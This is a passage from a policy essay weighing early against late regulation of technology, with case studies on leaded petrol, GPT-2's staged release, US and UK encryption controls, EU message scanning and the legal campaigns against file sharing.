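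A list of famous successes also leaves out the bans that nobody attempted. Motor vehicles kill around 40,000 people a year in the United States, but no American government has seriously tried to ban private cars. Governments took the lead out of petrol without banning cars, so their success with lead is little evidence of what would happen with products that people depend on as heavily as cars.

### Harm during the delay

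These restrictions also took a very long time, and the harm continued in the meantime. *Childhood Lead‐Exposure Prevention Through Predictive Mapping of At‐Risk Housing Nationwide* cites an estimate by McFarland and colleagues that childhood exposure to leaded petrol lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by about 824 million points in total, or about two and a half points per person. More than 170 million of them had had blood lead above the level that doctors considered worrying at the time. The phase-down stopped further damage but could not reverse what had already occurred.

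Adoption was responsible for only part of this delay. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, the evidence of its effect on children's intelligence arrived 56 years later, and the EPA had removed most of the remaining lead seven years after that. CFCs had been in use for over 40 years before Molina and Rowland's warning, and rich countries took another 22 years to end production. In both cases, the information half of Collingridge's dilemma caused more of the delay than the power half. The two are hard to separate completely, because a successful industry can also slow the search for evidence. For decades, lead companies funded much of the research on their product's safety.

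Even a short political delay was harmful. The EPA had planned to start limiting the lead in refiners' petrol in 1975 but postponed the limits until 1979. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* reports that a survey between 1976 and 1980 found more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in nearly 80% of American children aged six months to five years. American authorities now intervene at 3.5 micrograms per decilitre.

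An earlier rule against leaded petrol would have had to rest on suspicion, but there were grounds for suspicion. Public health scientists warned against the fuel at a federal conference in 1925. Lead was already well known as a poison, and refiners could have raised octane with alcohol instead, at a higher price. Few drivers then owned an engine that needed higher-octane fuel.

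## The case for waiting until the harms are known

A government that restricts products on suspicion, as the United States could have done with leaded petrol in 1925, will also restrict some that are safe. People who would rather wait think this happens often and causes large losses that hardly anyone notices. Adam Thierer (2016) made this case in *Permissionless Innovation*, a book for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. Under permissionless innovation, people may try out new technologies and business models without asking first, and society deals with any problems later. Thierer contrasts this with the precautionary principle, which requires developers to show first that an invention will do no harm.

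Thierer accepts some early restrictions, such as those on possessing uranium and bazookas, but he thinks whoever wants a restriction should have to justify it with a cost-benefit analysis. In his view, precaution may make sense against harm that is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. A disaster caused by a frontier system, one of the most capable AI models of its time, might be catastrophic and irreversible, but few people will agree that it is highly probable until it is close. Regulators who have to show all five may therefore be allowed to act only when it is too late, but much of the case for early AI rules survives if a harm only has to be irreversible and catastrophic.

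### What early rules cost

Thierer borrows a central argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who criticised the demand for "trial without error". If people must know how something will turn out before they try it, they cannot try anything new. Existing dangers then continue, including those the new product would have reduced.

Nuclear power may be an example of regulation causing harm. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) cites the writer J. Storrs Hall, who blames regulation for cutting short what engineers could have learned from building reactors and advanced aircraft. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, gives estimates of 13,200 American deaths from respiratory illness caused by coal-fired power stations in 2010, and about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. If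 strict rules stopped reactors from replacing some of those coal plants, the rules led to deaths that nobody counted against them. But the article also credits nuclear power's good safety record to precautions at every level, from equipment to training, so looser rules might have led to more accidents as well as more reactors.

Thierer's own, smaller example is Free World Dialup, an American start-up that offered free calls over the internet in the early 2000s. Its lawyers sought approval from the Federal Communications Commission, which took 18 months to confirm that telephone regulations did not apply. Skype's foreign founders went ahead without asking and gained a lasting two-year lead, and Free World Dialup eventually closed. The delay ruined the company, but the public still got free calls and would have lost out only if Skype had needed permission too.

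Early rules may also outlast their purpose. Jack Clark (2024) wrote in *Import AI 375* that "policy is a ratchet", meaning that governments rarely give up a power, so whatever they receive today is the least they will have in future. Clark co-founded the AI company Anthropic and takes the risks of AI seriously, but this was one reason he opposed proposals such as a licence to develop AI systems.

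Governments sometimes lift early restrictions. In the 1970s, some scientists feared that experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, could release something catastrophic. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how the research stopped while experts assessed the risk, then resumed under stricter laboratory rules. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information from its $99 home genetic test, and later let it sell a more limited version. Scientists and a company with a great deal to gain could press for these restrictions to end. By Olson's logic about small groups, a rule that protects established companies from newcomers is more likely to last, because the people with the most at stake want to keep it.

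### Thierer's reply to the Collingridge dilemma

Thierer responds to Collingridge in a post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most regulation of technology. He complains that scholars who cite Collingridge's dilemma generally want to control technologies early but seldom explain how. The specific proposals they do make, such as a federal robotics commission, would require officials to make rules about harms that may never occur. He argues that people can still adapt after a technology has spread, by developing new habits, norms and tools, and will "muddle through" as they have before.

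This is a reasonable reply to the view that late control is hopeless, but it assumes that people can recognise the harm and do something about it. Email users learned to distrust strangers who promised them money, but children who breathed lead could not adapt to it, and their parents did not know to protect them from it. Many proposals for early control are vague, but that does not show that late control will work.

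Waiting does not guarantee knowledge either. Collingridge noted that a few experts can come to dominate a field. Genus and Stirling call this the Kehoe problem, after the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, whose findings led to a mistaken threshold for safe exposure. Such errors can last for decades. A government that waits for better evidence therefore has to fund independent research in the meantime. Despite the warning about ratchets, Clark wants governments to monitor the abilities of AI systems and their effects on society.

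### GPT-2 as a test of early caution

People on both sides cite OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a language model that could write fairly coherent text. In announcing it in February 2019, OpenAI warned that people might use such models to produce misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing, so it published only a small version at first. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes the staged release that followed, in which OpenAI published larger versions over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. The versions ranged from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

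Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that specialists in language technology reacted largely negatively to OpenAI's decision to release GPT-2 gradually, and that some accused the company of seeking publicity for a model that was nothing special. Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that the gradual release was thoughtful but perhaps did not need "all the fanfare".

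When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it also published what it had learned:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Do people believe the text? | Cornell researchers' survey gave the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next largest and 6.07 for the one below that |
| Could extremists use it? | Yes; researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions that produced propaganda for four ideologies |
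| Can software recognise the text? | About 95% of the time, which OpenAI considered too low to rely on alone |
| Had anyone misused it? | OpenAI found people discussing spam and phishing, but no strong evidence of actual misuse |

OpenAI became more willing to release its largest model because that model's output was only slightly more credible than the next largest's. Other developers had also published larger models since August, so there was less reason to withhold it.

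Clark, who had been OpenAI's policy director, reviewed the episode five years later. All the misuses OpenAI predicted did happen, but mostly much later and with much better models, and by 2024 they had done less damage than Clark had expected. OpenAI had imagined attackers as skilled as itself, but abuse spread when simple interfaces made the technology easy for anyone to use. OpenAI also did not foresee people filling the internet with poor writing to make money, which Clark considered probably the most disruptive use.

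Clark suspects that restricting GPT-2 backfired by provoking other developers to build and publish similar models. The restriction could not have lasted long anyway, because training became much less expensive. Clark roughly estimates that training GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and about $500 in 2024. Those who would rather wait can cite GPT-2 as a case where experts restricted a technology because of dangers that were years away.

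Supporters of early caution can answer that the restriction did very little harm. Researchers waited nine months for the largest version and had smaller ones to work with in the meantime. Clark said in 2019 that the AI community would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the project, presents the time between releases as a chance to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. But the method works only if the developer keeps the unreleased model secure. Stability AI planned something similar for its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after the company let people use a hosted version.

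The lack of misuse in 2019 could mean that the model was harmless or that the precaution worked, although the second explanation is weaker because smaller versions were public throughout. OpenAI's forecasts offer a better lesson, since the company was fairly good at predicting what would go wrong but bad at predicting when. That is a stronger argument against strict rules with a fixed starting date than against a short delay that a company can end whenever it likes. Clark also conceded that significant regulation may be necessary if AI keeps improving as expected, and models far more capable than those of 2024 are now in use.

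### Collingridge's own remedy

Thierer thinks the Collingridge dilemma implies that technologies should be controlled in advance, but Collingridge had little faith in predictions and wanted societies to choose technologies that they could correct later. According to the definition quoted in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996), a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, then fix it at little expense before it does much damage.

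Genus and Stirling describe several ways to do this. A society can keep more than one technology available, prefer small units to large ones, and avoid high fixed costs when it doesn't know what correcting a mistake would cost. For example, an electricity system with many small generators can change direction more easily than one with a few large power stations, though it may lose economies of scale. Collingridge also warned that planners can trap themselves by building large power stations because they expect demand to grow. Consumers get used to the plentiful supply, and the growth in demand then appears to prove the planners right.

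For an AI product, the remedy would favour a hosted model over an open-weight one, and customers who can leave. Suppose the insurer that would have to spend €1 million to change models could instead pay €50,000 a year to keep its claims software working with a second provider's model, so that changing would cost almost nothing. The insurer would break even if the chance of a forced change were 5% a year. Below that, it would save money by remaining dependent on one provider, even though its dependence makes it harder for a regulator to protect everyone else.

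Croy's main objection is that flexibility costs money and nobody knows early on how much to buy. In 1908, no carmaker could have budgeted for monitoring air pollution that nobody had foreseen. If future mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money spent preparing for them is wasted. Croy therefore suggests a weaker rule, that developers should always include some easily corrected options among those they pursue. This seems more workable than Collingridge's version, and it does not require anyone to give up a valuable technology merely because it would be hard to reverse.

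Legislators can make their rules easy to reverse as well. Thierer proposes that every new technology law expire after 18 months to two years unless legislators renew it. This would address much of Clark's ratchet, but a good rule would also expire just as the product was gaining users who might oppose its renewal. In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany suggests passing laws now that would take effect only if a specified harm appeared. Such a law might restrict children's access to AI if research found that AI damaged their education. The political fight would then take place before most users had anything to lose, though they could still demand repeal once the law took effect. Officials would also need a measure of harm that the industry could not dispute for years.

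### An illustrative calculation

Some simple arithmetic shows where the case for waiting is strong. Suppose a regulator can restrict a new product now, at a cost of c, and prevent all the harm it would do. The cost includes benefits that the public loses. If the regulator waits and the product is safe, it pays nothing. If the product is harmful, which has probability p, the total harm without any restriction is H. A late restriction then costs k times as much as an early one and prevents only a share f of the harm, its remaining effect. The expected cost of waiting is p[kc + (1 − f)H], so early action is better when

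c < p[kc + (1 − f)H].

The following figures are invented, with c = 10 and H = 100 throughout.

| p | k | f | Cost of acting early | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 × (10 + 0) = 1 | Waiting, easily |
| 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 × (30 + 0) = 3 | Waiting |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.1 × (10 + 70) = 8 | Waiting, narrowly |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.1 × (30 + 70) = 10 | Neither |
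| 0.2 | 3 | 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 × (30 + 70) = 20 | Acting early |

In this example, the remaining effect of a late restriction matters more than the rise in its cost, because the harm is ten times the cost of early action. Tripling the restriction's cost adds 2 to the expected cost of waiting, while cutting its remaining effect from 1 to 0.3 adds 7. If the harm were closer to the cost of early action, the rise in cost would matter more.

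When k is 3 and f is 0.3, a late restriction costs 30 and prevents harm worth 30, so the regulator gains nothing by acting. If k were any higher, the restriction would cost more than it saved. A restriction can therefore come too late to be worthwhile even if the government can still impose it. In that case a sensible regulator would leave the product alone and accept the harm, so waiting never has to cost more than pH on average.

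Collingridge would have objected to this calculation because, as Croy explains, he thought that people deciding about a new technology do not know the probabilities and may not even know the possible outcomes. A regulator can still use the formula to find how high p must be to justify acting early. The threshold is 10% with k = 3 and f = 0.3, but it rises to 100% with k = 1 and f = 1, in which case early action is never better.

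The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- **Harm during the wait.** The formula contains no dates. Harm that occurs before the regulator acts appears only as a lower f, so the formula does not show how much each further year of waiting costs.
- **Irreversible harm.** A 10% chance of losing 100 counts the same as a 0.01% chance of losing 100,000. If the larger loss is one from which a society cannot recover, there will be no later decision in which to correct the mistake.
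- **Early rules that fail.** If the early restriction prevents only half the harm, acting early and waiting cost the same in the last row of the table, 20 each.
- **Learning through use.** An early ban may prevent anyone from discovering that the product is safe, or how to make it safer. The public then goes on losing its benefits for as long as the ban lasts.

The first two omissions favour acting early, and the last two favour waiting. People may disagree about timing because they disagree about p, but even those who agree on p can reach opposite conclusions if they expect different values of f and k. Past restrictions provide some evidence about both f and k. For example, acting late on leaded petrol was still affordable, but it could not help the people who had already grown up breathing lead.

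According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, where scientists already understand how a product causes harm, as with most air pollution, advocates of control often lose "the first round or two" and win later, as the harm grows and cleaner methods improve. The delay is tolerable only if nature does not suddenly collapse or suffer permanent damage in the meantime. Control takes longer when scientists have to establish a new cause of harm, because honest doubts mix with the objections of companies that have something to lose. The article places AI in an even harder group, technologies with so many uses that a rule for the whole technology is likely to cover too much or too little. A late rule against one known harm from one product avoids much of that difficulty.

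## Can a restriction reach copies already in use? Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number, called a key, so that only someone with the right key can read it. If the encryption is strong, nobody can find the key by trying every possibility, and police who intercept the message with a warrant get meaningless characters. This caused the American government little trouble before the 1970s. Cryptography was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the government classified the most advanced techniques, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). Academic research and personal computers then made strong encryption available to anyone. Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control* quotes a classified 1992 FBI report warning that unregulated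 encryption would create "an electronic sanctuary" for criminals.

Officials who wanted to prevent this faced a difficulty that did not arise with leaded petrol or CFCs. Encryption can be software, which people can copy for free and keep using no matter what its author or the government later decides.

### From PGP to the end of the export limits

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email and files. He worked faster because Joe Biden, then a senator, had added a passage to a bill saying the government should be able to read encrypted data. Americans could legally give encryption software to one another, but exporting it without a licence was a federal crime. Zimmermann said he would share the program only with fellow citizens, but it soon spread around the world.

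US Customs opened an investigation in 1993, but federal prosecutors announced in 1996 that they would not bring charges, without giving a reason. In the meantime, MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the export rules didn't cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed copy of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. A conviction might have frightened other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies of PGP already in use.

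The Clinton administration proposed an alternative in April 1993. The Clipper chip would encrypt telephone calls, and later chips would encrypt data from computers, but the government would keep a way to decrypt them. This arrangement, called key escrow, was meant to work as follows:

1. The manufacturer gave each chip a permanent key, and two federal agencies each stored half of it.
2. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new temporary key.
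3. Before the conversation began, the chip sent a short block of data containing its serial number and the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its permanent key.
4. Police with a court order could read the serial number, collect both halves of the permanent key, recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

The receiving chip checked the block and refused to work without a valid one. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found that this check relied on a 16-bit number, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate false blocks until the chip accepted one, which took less than an hour on average with the hardware Blaze tested. The user could then use the government's strong encryption with a block that was useless to the police.

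The wait made Blaze's trick awkward for telephone calls, and the government could have fixed the flaw with a longer check. Poor sales were a bigger problem. AT&T sold a telephone device with the chip, mostly to government agencies. Foreigners had little reason to buy a device whose calls the U.S. government could decrypt, and Americans who cared about privacy could buy or download other encryption products.

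Few people encrypted anything in 1993, so mass adoption can't explain why Clipper failed. But the government acted after knowledge of encryption had spread. Academics had published the essential mathematics in the 1970s, and by 1990 cryptographers were holding annual conferences in Europe, Asia and Australasia as well as in California.

The export controls had more effect. For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export only products with keys of 40 bits or fewer. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so small differences in length matter a great deal:

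| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | About 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | About 3.4 × 10^38 | About 10^22 years |

Keys of 40 bits were already too short at the time, even though few attackers could test a billion keys per second. In 1995 a French researcher, using otherwise idle computers, took eight days to break a message encrypted by the export version of the Netscape browser.

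Daniel Bernstein sued the government over the controls in 1995, with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He had written a short program called Snuffle, which turned a type of function that people could legally export into an encryption tool, and the government would not let him publish it abroad. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. President Clinton transferred civilian encryption to a different set of export rules in November 1996. Patel struck those down too, but the government obtained a stay while it appealed.

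In January 2000, before the courts had settled the case, the administration let companies export consumer products with keys of any length to most countries after one technical review. It also allowed the export of most publicly available source code.

### What defeated the controls

Historians have proposed several explanations for the government's retreat. Jarvis and Martin examined the spread of public knowledge, the court cases, opposition in Congress and the objections of industry. They concluded that the decisive factor in ending key escrow was the industry's argument that it would hold back American technology companies abroad.

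Their evidence has limits. They asked 55 people for interviews, and about a dozen agreed. As they acknowledge, former officials may still be bound by secrecy, and both officials and activists had reputations to defend. But the explanation fits what people said at the time. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended that American policy promote the widespread use of cryptography. Tech Monitor reported that the council had found export controls were damaging the country's information technology industry. The council wanted the controls relaxed but not abolished.

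The courts probably mattered less. Lawsuits put pressure on the administration but never forced it to give up the controls. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the new rules came out before the rehearing. Another judge had dismissed a suit by Phil Karn, an engineer who wanted to export a disk with encryption code from a book. The book had already sold more than 1,500 copies overseas, but the judge considered the restriction on the disk a political question.

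Congress didn't force the White House to withdraw Clipper either. Members introduced bills for and against key escrow, but none passed. Pednekar-Magal and Shields, whose 2003 study Jarvis and Martin discuss, thought the White House withdrew Clipper because Congress would otherwise have overruled it. That is possible, but nobody can check what Congress would have done.

Free copies of PGP made the controls nearly useless against a careful criminal, but most people never installed it. Its wider effect was to weaken the case for the export limits. If foreigners could get strong encryption from the internet or a non-American supplier, the limits cost American companies sales without keeping much from anyone. Online shopping made this more important because customers wanted their card numbers protected. The industry's argument may have been the one that persuaded the White House, but it depended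 on the free copies and foreign suppliers.

This was a political failure. The government gave way mainly because companies feared losing future customers. Pierson's work on policy feedback would instead predict a revolt by people about to lose encryption they already used, which did not happen.

### How much the controls delayed

The controls still had a large effect while they lasted. In principle they applied only to exports, but companies that had to make a weak version for export often sold the same version at home, as Jarvis and Martin explain. As a result, many Americans used weaker encryption than the law allowed them.

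Encryption reached most people only in the 2010s, when companies began switching it on by default. In April 2016, WhatsApp, which had about a billion users, finished introducing end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a conversation hold the keys and the company cannot read the messages. The export limits can explain only part of the delay, since the government had lifted most of them in 2000. PGP was difficult to use, and many companies saw little reason to encrypt everything until Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. Even so, the controls probably gave investigators and intelligence agencies several more years of readable messages.

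They also created a security problem that lasted longer than they did. To comply with the rules, programmers had added weak "export-grade" encryption to the software that protects websites. Much of that software still supported it in 2015, when researchers discovered two ways to exploit it. In one, called FREAK, an attacker positioned between a browser and a website could make them use a 512-bit RSA key, which was weak enough to export. (RSA keys have to be much longer than the keys in the table to be equally secure.) The attacker could then break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power, and read or alter what the browser and website sent each other. The NSA's website was among those affected.

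Logjam, which researchers announced two months after FREAK, exploited a similar weakness in another method of agreeing on keys. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Software makers released updates for both flaws, but the episode shows that a restriction can also become entrenched. The weak encryption remained in copies of software 15 years after the US government abandoned its rule, because nobody had thought to remove it.

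### Britain and Apple

By 2015 the dispute had returned. New America's *Doomed to Repeat History?*, published that year, compares the new conflict between technology companies, privacy advocates and security agencies to the one in the 1990s. In 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple unlock Syed Farook's iPhone, which, according to Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy*, made encryption a topic of everyday conversation for many Americans. By then most people got their encryption from a few large companies, which gave governments the control points they had lacked with PGP.

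Britain used one of them. Apple offers an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection, which stores the keys to most iCloud data only on the customer's devices, so Apple cannot read the data even if a court orders it to. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the British government can issue a secret "technical capability notice", which requires a company to maintain its ability to help investigators. The press reported in February 2025 that Apple had received such a notice, and Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users later that month. AppleInsider's *Apple turns off data protection in the UK* explains that this let the company obey the law without building a secret way into its encryption.

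The withdrawal affected only part of what Apple encrypts. Apple lists ten types of data that new British users can no longer protect with end-to-end encryption, including backups, photos and notes. Fifteen others, such as saved passwords and health records, are still end-to-end encrypted, as are iMessage and FaceTime. Since customers had to turn on Advanced Data Protection themselves, most lost an option they had never used. That may have made the change easier to accept than removing encryption from a messaging app would have been.

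Apple could not do the same for people who had already turned the setting on, because the keys were on their devices. It said it would give them time to turn it off themselves if they wanted to keep their iCloud accounts. According to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), new British users still could not turn the setting on as of 21 November 2026, and Apple had not yet given existing users a deadline. The restriction reached new users at once but had not reached existing ones after 21 months. Apple can still enforce it on them because they need its servers to use iCloud, whereas Zimmermann had no such control over PGP users.

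Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* says the first notice to Apple was reported to apply worldwide, and that the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that Britain had replaced it with one covering only "British users". Apple filed a second complaint, which Liberty (2026) disclosed in August. On 19 November the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, confirmed for the first time that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin's (2026) *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* reports that the judges rejected the government's argument that even confirming this would harm national security. They have not yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and will hear that question in the first half of 2027.

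The government says the notice only requires Apple to keep helping the police as it has done for years. Apple can do so for customers without the setting. But a suspect can still encrypt files with another program, such as one of PGP's free successors, before uploading them. How much this matters depends on how many suspects bother to do it. Martin notes that technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals would not just change services once they learned that investigators had a way in. GCHQ has an interest in that conclusion, though it also has more experience of suspects' habits than its critics do.

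### The European proposal to scan messages

The European Union has tried to restrict encryption more openly and with less success. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that included scanning private messages, even encrypted ones. A company cannot read an end-to-end encrypted message in transit, so it would have to scan the message on the user's device, usually before encryption, a method called client-side scanning. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites security researchers who argued in 2021 that this method amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. It also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a child protection organisation, which says that software can match known abuse images effectively while preserving privacy.

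EU governments dropped the explicit obligation to scan in November 2025, according to an article quoted in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). The interim law now in force lets companies choose to scan for abuse material. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reports that this law runs until April 2028 and exempts end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal.

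By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages from the permanent law as well, but a leaked proposal then put that in doubt. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, which chairs the governments' side of the talks, has suggested removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The European Parliament wants searches to target specific suspects, with a judge's approval, according to Rudl's *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026). Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, reports that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. The negotiators plan to finish on 8 December, but an agreement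 is far from certain. The interim law continues if they don't reach one.

More than four years after the Commission's proposal, the EU has not made anyone scan encrypted messages. It had control points, since a handful of companies run the most popular apps, but it lacked political agreement. The size of WhatsApp's audience may have made politicians cautious, but the main objection, that the state should not search everyone's messages without suspicion, would apply equally to a new app with few users. The case is therefore only weak evidence that mass adoption prevents restriction.

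Britain's order was much narrower, covering one company and an optional setting. The government issued it in secret under an existing law. The EU needed a new law for a whole class of products, which gave opponents years to organise.

### The remaining effect and the cost of delay

For encryption, the harm is the crimes that police fail to prevent or solve because they can't read the evidence. A single value of f, the remaining effect of a late restriction, would be misleading because f depends on which people the restriction reaches.

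Suppose, using invented numbers, that encryption obstructs 1,000 investigations a year. In 700 of them the suspect uses whatever came with the phone, and in the other 300 the suspect would install a separate program if necessary. A rule that reaches the large companies would help with the 700 cases, so f would be 0.7 if every case involved equal harm. If the 300 careful suspects caused 80% of the harm, f would be 0.2. Police can therefore be right that the rule would open most suspects' phones, and cryptographers can be right that it would miss the most dangerous people.

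For those people, f has been close to zero since PGP spread in the early 1990s. A rule made in 1990 might not have done much better, because a competent programmer could already have written a similar program from published research.

The relative cost of acting late, k, also depends on the measure. A general limit on strong encryption would have disrupted few people's routines in 1993 but would now weaken banking, shopping and medical records, so its k is very high. Britain's narrower order withdrew one optional setting and appears to have inconvenienced most customers only modestly, so its k may be not far above 1. An early restriction can also do more harm than it seems to at the time. The people who approved the 40-bit limit did not anticipate the FREAK and Logjam attacks.

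Encryption is an imperfect guide to AI because an encryption algorithm is so small that protesters in the 1990s wore T-shirts with a working one printed on them. It runs on any ordinary computer, a programmer can rewrite it from a textbook, and a sound algorithm with a long enough key can remain useful for decades without improvement.

Training a frontier system takes a data centre full of specialised chips, and running one usually takes costly hardware. Few organisations could afford to reproduce one, even with a full technical description. Frontier systems also fall behind newer models within months, so a government that could not recall old copies might still control access to the best systems by regulating the companies that build and host them. Open-weight models are closer to PGP because anyone can copy the files, though the largest ones still need expensive hardware. An old copy also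 keeps any dangerous abilities it had at release, even after better models appear.

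## Does closing the main service end the practice? File sharing

Nobody could switch off PGP once people had copied it. Napster, the first service through which millions of people copied music from one another, was easier to stop because one company ran it. An American court forced it offline two years after its launch, but people went on sharing files through other services. Over the next two decades, record companies sued users, police seized servers and courts ordered internet providers to block websites. Economists measured how several of these actions affected piracy and sales, so there is unusually good evidence on where users go when a popular service disappears.

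### From Napster to BitTorrent

Shawn Fanning, an American student, released Napster in 1999. It worked in three steps:

1. When users logged in, the program sent Napster's servers a list of the songs on their computers.
2. When someone searched for a song, the servers replied with a list of users who were online and had it.
3. The searcher's computer copied the song directly from one of theirs.

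Napster never stored the music, but users couldn't find a song without its index. The company could therefore hide a song from every user by removing its title from the index.

Record companies sued Napster, and in March 2001 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered it to block the songs the companies listed. Users evaded Napster's filter by misspelling names. In July she told the company to stay offline until the filter blocked every listed song, and the free service never returned.

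Napster had 26.4 million users in February 2001, according to the measurement firm Jupiter Media Metrix. Another firm, Webnoize, estimated that people downloaded about 2.8 billion files through Napster that month, and about 3 billion through four rival services in August, just after Napster closed. These estimates were rough, but they don't show a decline in file sharing.

The rivals and successors were harder to control:

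| System | How users find files | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Napster (1999) | The company's servers list every file | The company |
| Gnutella (2000) | Each computer passes a search on to its neighbours | Nobody |
| Kazaa (2001) | Some users' faster computers serve as temporary indexes | Nobody, though a company distributed the program |
| BitTorrent (2001) | Websites list small files that help a program find other people with the same song or film | Each website's operator, for that site only |

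Programmers at a subsidiary of the internet company AOL wrote Gnutella. AOL withdrew it after a day, but people had already downloaded it, and others soon wrote compatible programs. Gnutella had no central index, so its searches were poor. If every computer had four neighbours, a search that stopped after seven steps could reach at most 4,372 computers, however many were online. Kazaa's temporary indexes reduced this problem. BitTorrent partly reversed the move away from central services, because its users relied on websites such as The Pirate Bay, but anyone could copy such a site's small files to a new address. Sites that host AI model weights pose a related problem, though with much larger files.

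Quintais and Poort (2019) explain in *The Decline of Online Piracy* that these services generally avoided storing music or films centrally to escape liability. This worked at first. Lower American courts ruled for Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed file-sharing programs, because neither company could stop its users from copying a particular song. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned those rulings in *MGM v. Grokster*, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement. Both companies had courted former Napster users, and neither had tried to filter out copyrighted files.

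Grokster closed a few months after the ruling. The ruling let the industry punish companies that had deliberately avoided becoming control points, but it could not turn them into control points afterward. Programs that people had already installed mostly kept working.

### Suing the users

The Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) had meanwhile begun taking legal action against individuals. It sued 261 people in September 2003 and had pursued about 35,000 when it ended the campaign in 2008. Most settled for a few thousand dollars. If 20 million Americans shared files in those years, fewer than one in 500 faced a claim.

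The campaign still had a large effect on how much people shared. Quintais and Poort describe research by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who tracked more than 2,000 file sharers. After the suits began, most heavy sharers typically offered 90% fewer files, and light sharers about two-thirds fewer. But those who kept sharing offered more files again once a court made it harder for the RIAA to get their names from internet providers. Some sharers may also have moved to networks the researchers couldn't see.

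Most of the music also remained available. If 100 people offer a song and 90 of them stop, anyone who wants it can still copy it from the other ten. A restriction therefore has to stop almost everyone from sharing before downloaders notice much difference.

### Sweden and France

In April 2009 a new Swedish law made it easier for copyright holders to identify and sue file sharers. On the day it took effect, traffic through the country's internet exchange points peaked at about 110 gigabits per second instead of the usual 160, according to CircleID's *Sweden’s Internet Traffic Drops by a Third*.

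Adermon and Liang (2014), in *Piracy and music sales*, compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, which had no such reform at the time. They estimate that over the first six months the law reduced Swedish internet traffic by 16% and increased music sales by 36%. Both effects then disappeared almost completely, probably because the authorities did little to enforce the law. Total traffic is a crude measure of piracy because it includes all other online activity, but the sales figures also suggest a temporary fall in piracy. An earlier version of the study, *Piracy, Music and Movies* (2010), found no significant effect on cinema tickets or DVDs.

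France tried warning file sharers under a 2009 law known as Hadopi. A government agency emailed first-time offenders and sent repeat offenders a registered letter. After a third offence within a year, a judge could suspend the person's internet account for up to a month. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) compared French sales on Apple's iTunes store with those in five other European countries and concluded that the law had raised French sales by 22–25%.

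The increase began in spring 2009, while parliament was still debating the law and more than a year before the agency sent its first warning. By May 2011, when the data end, nobody had received a penalty. Publicity must have caused most of the increase, either by frightening people or by telling them about legal services.

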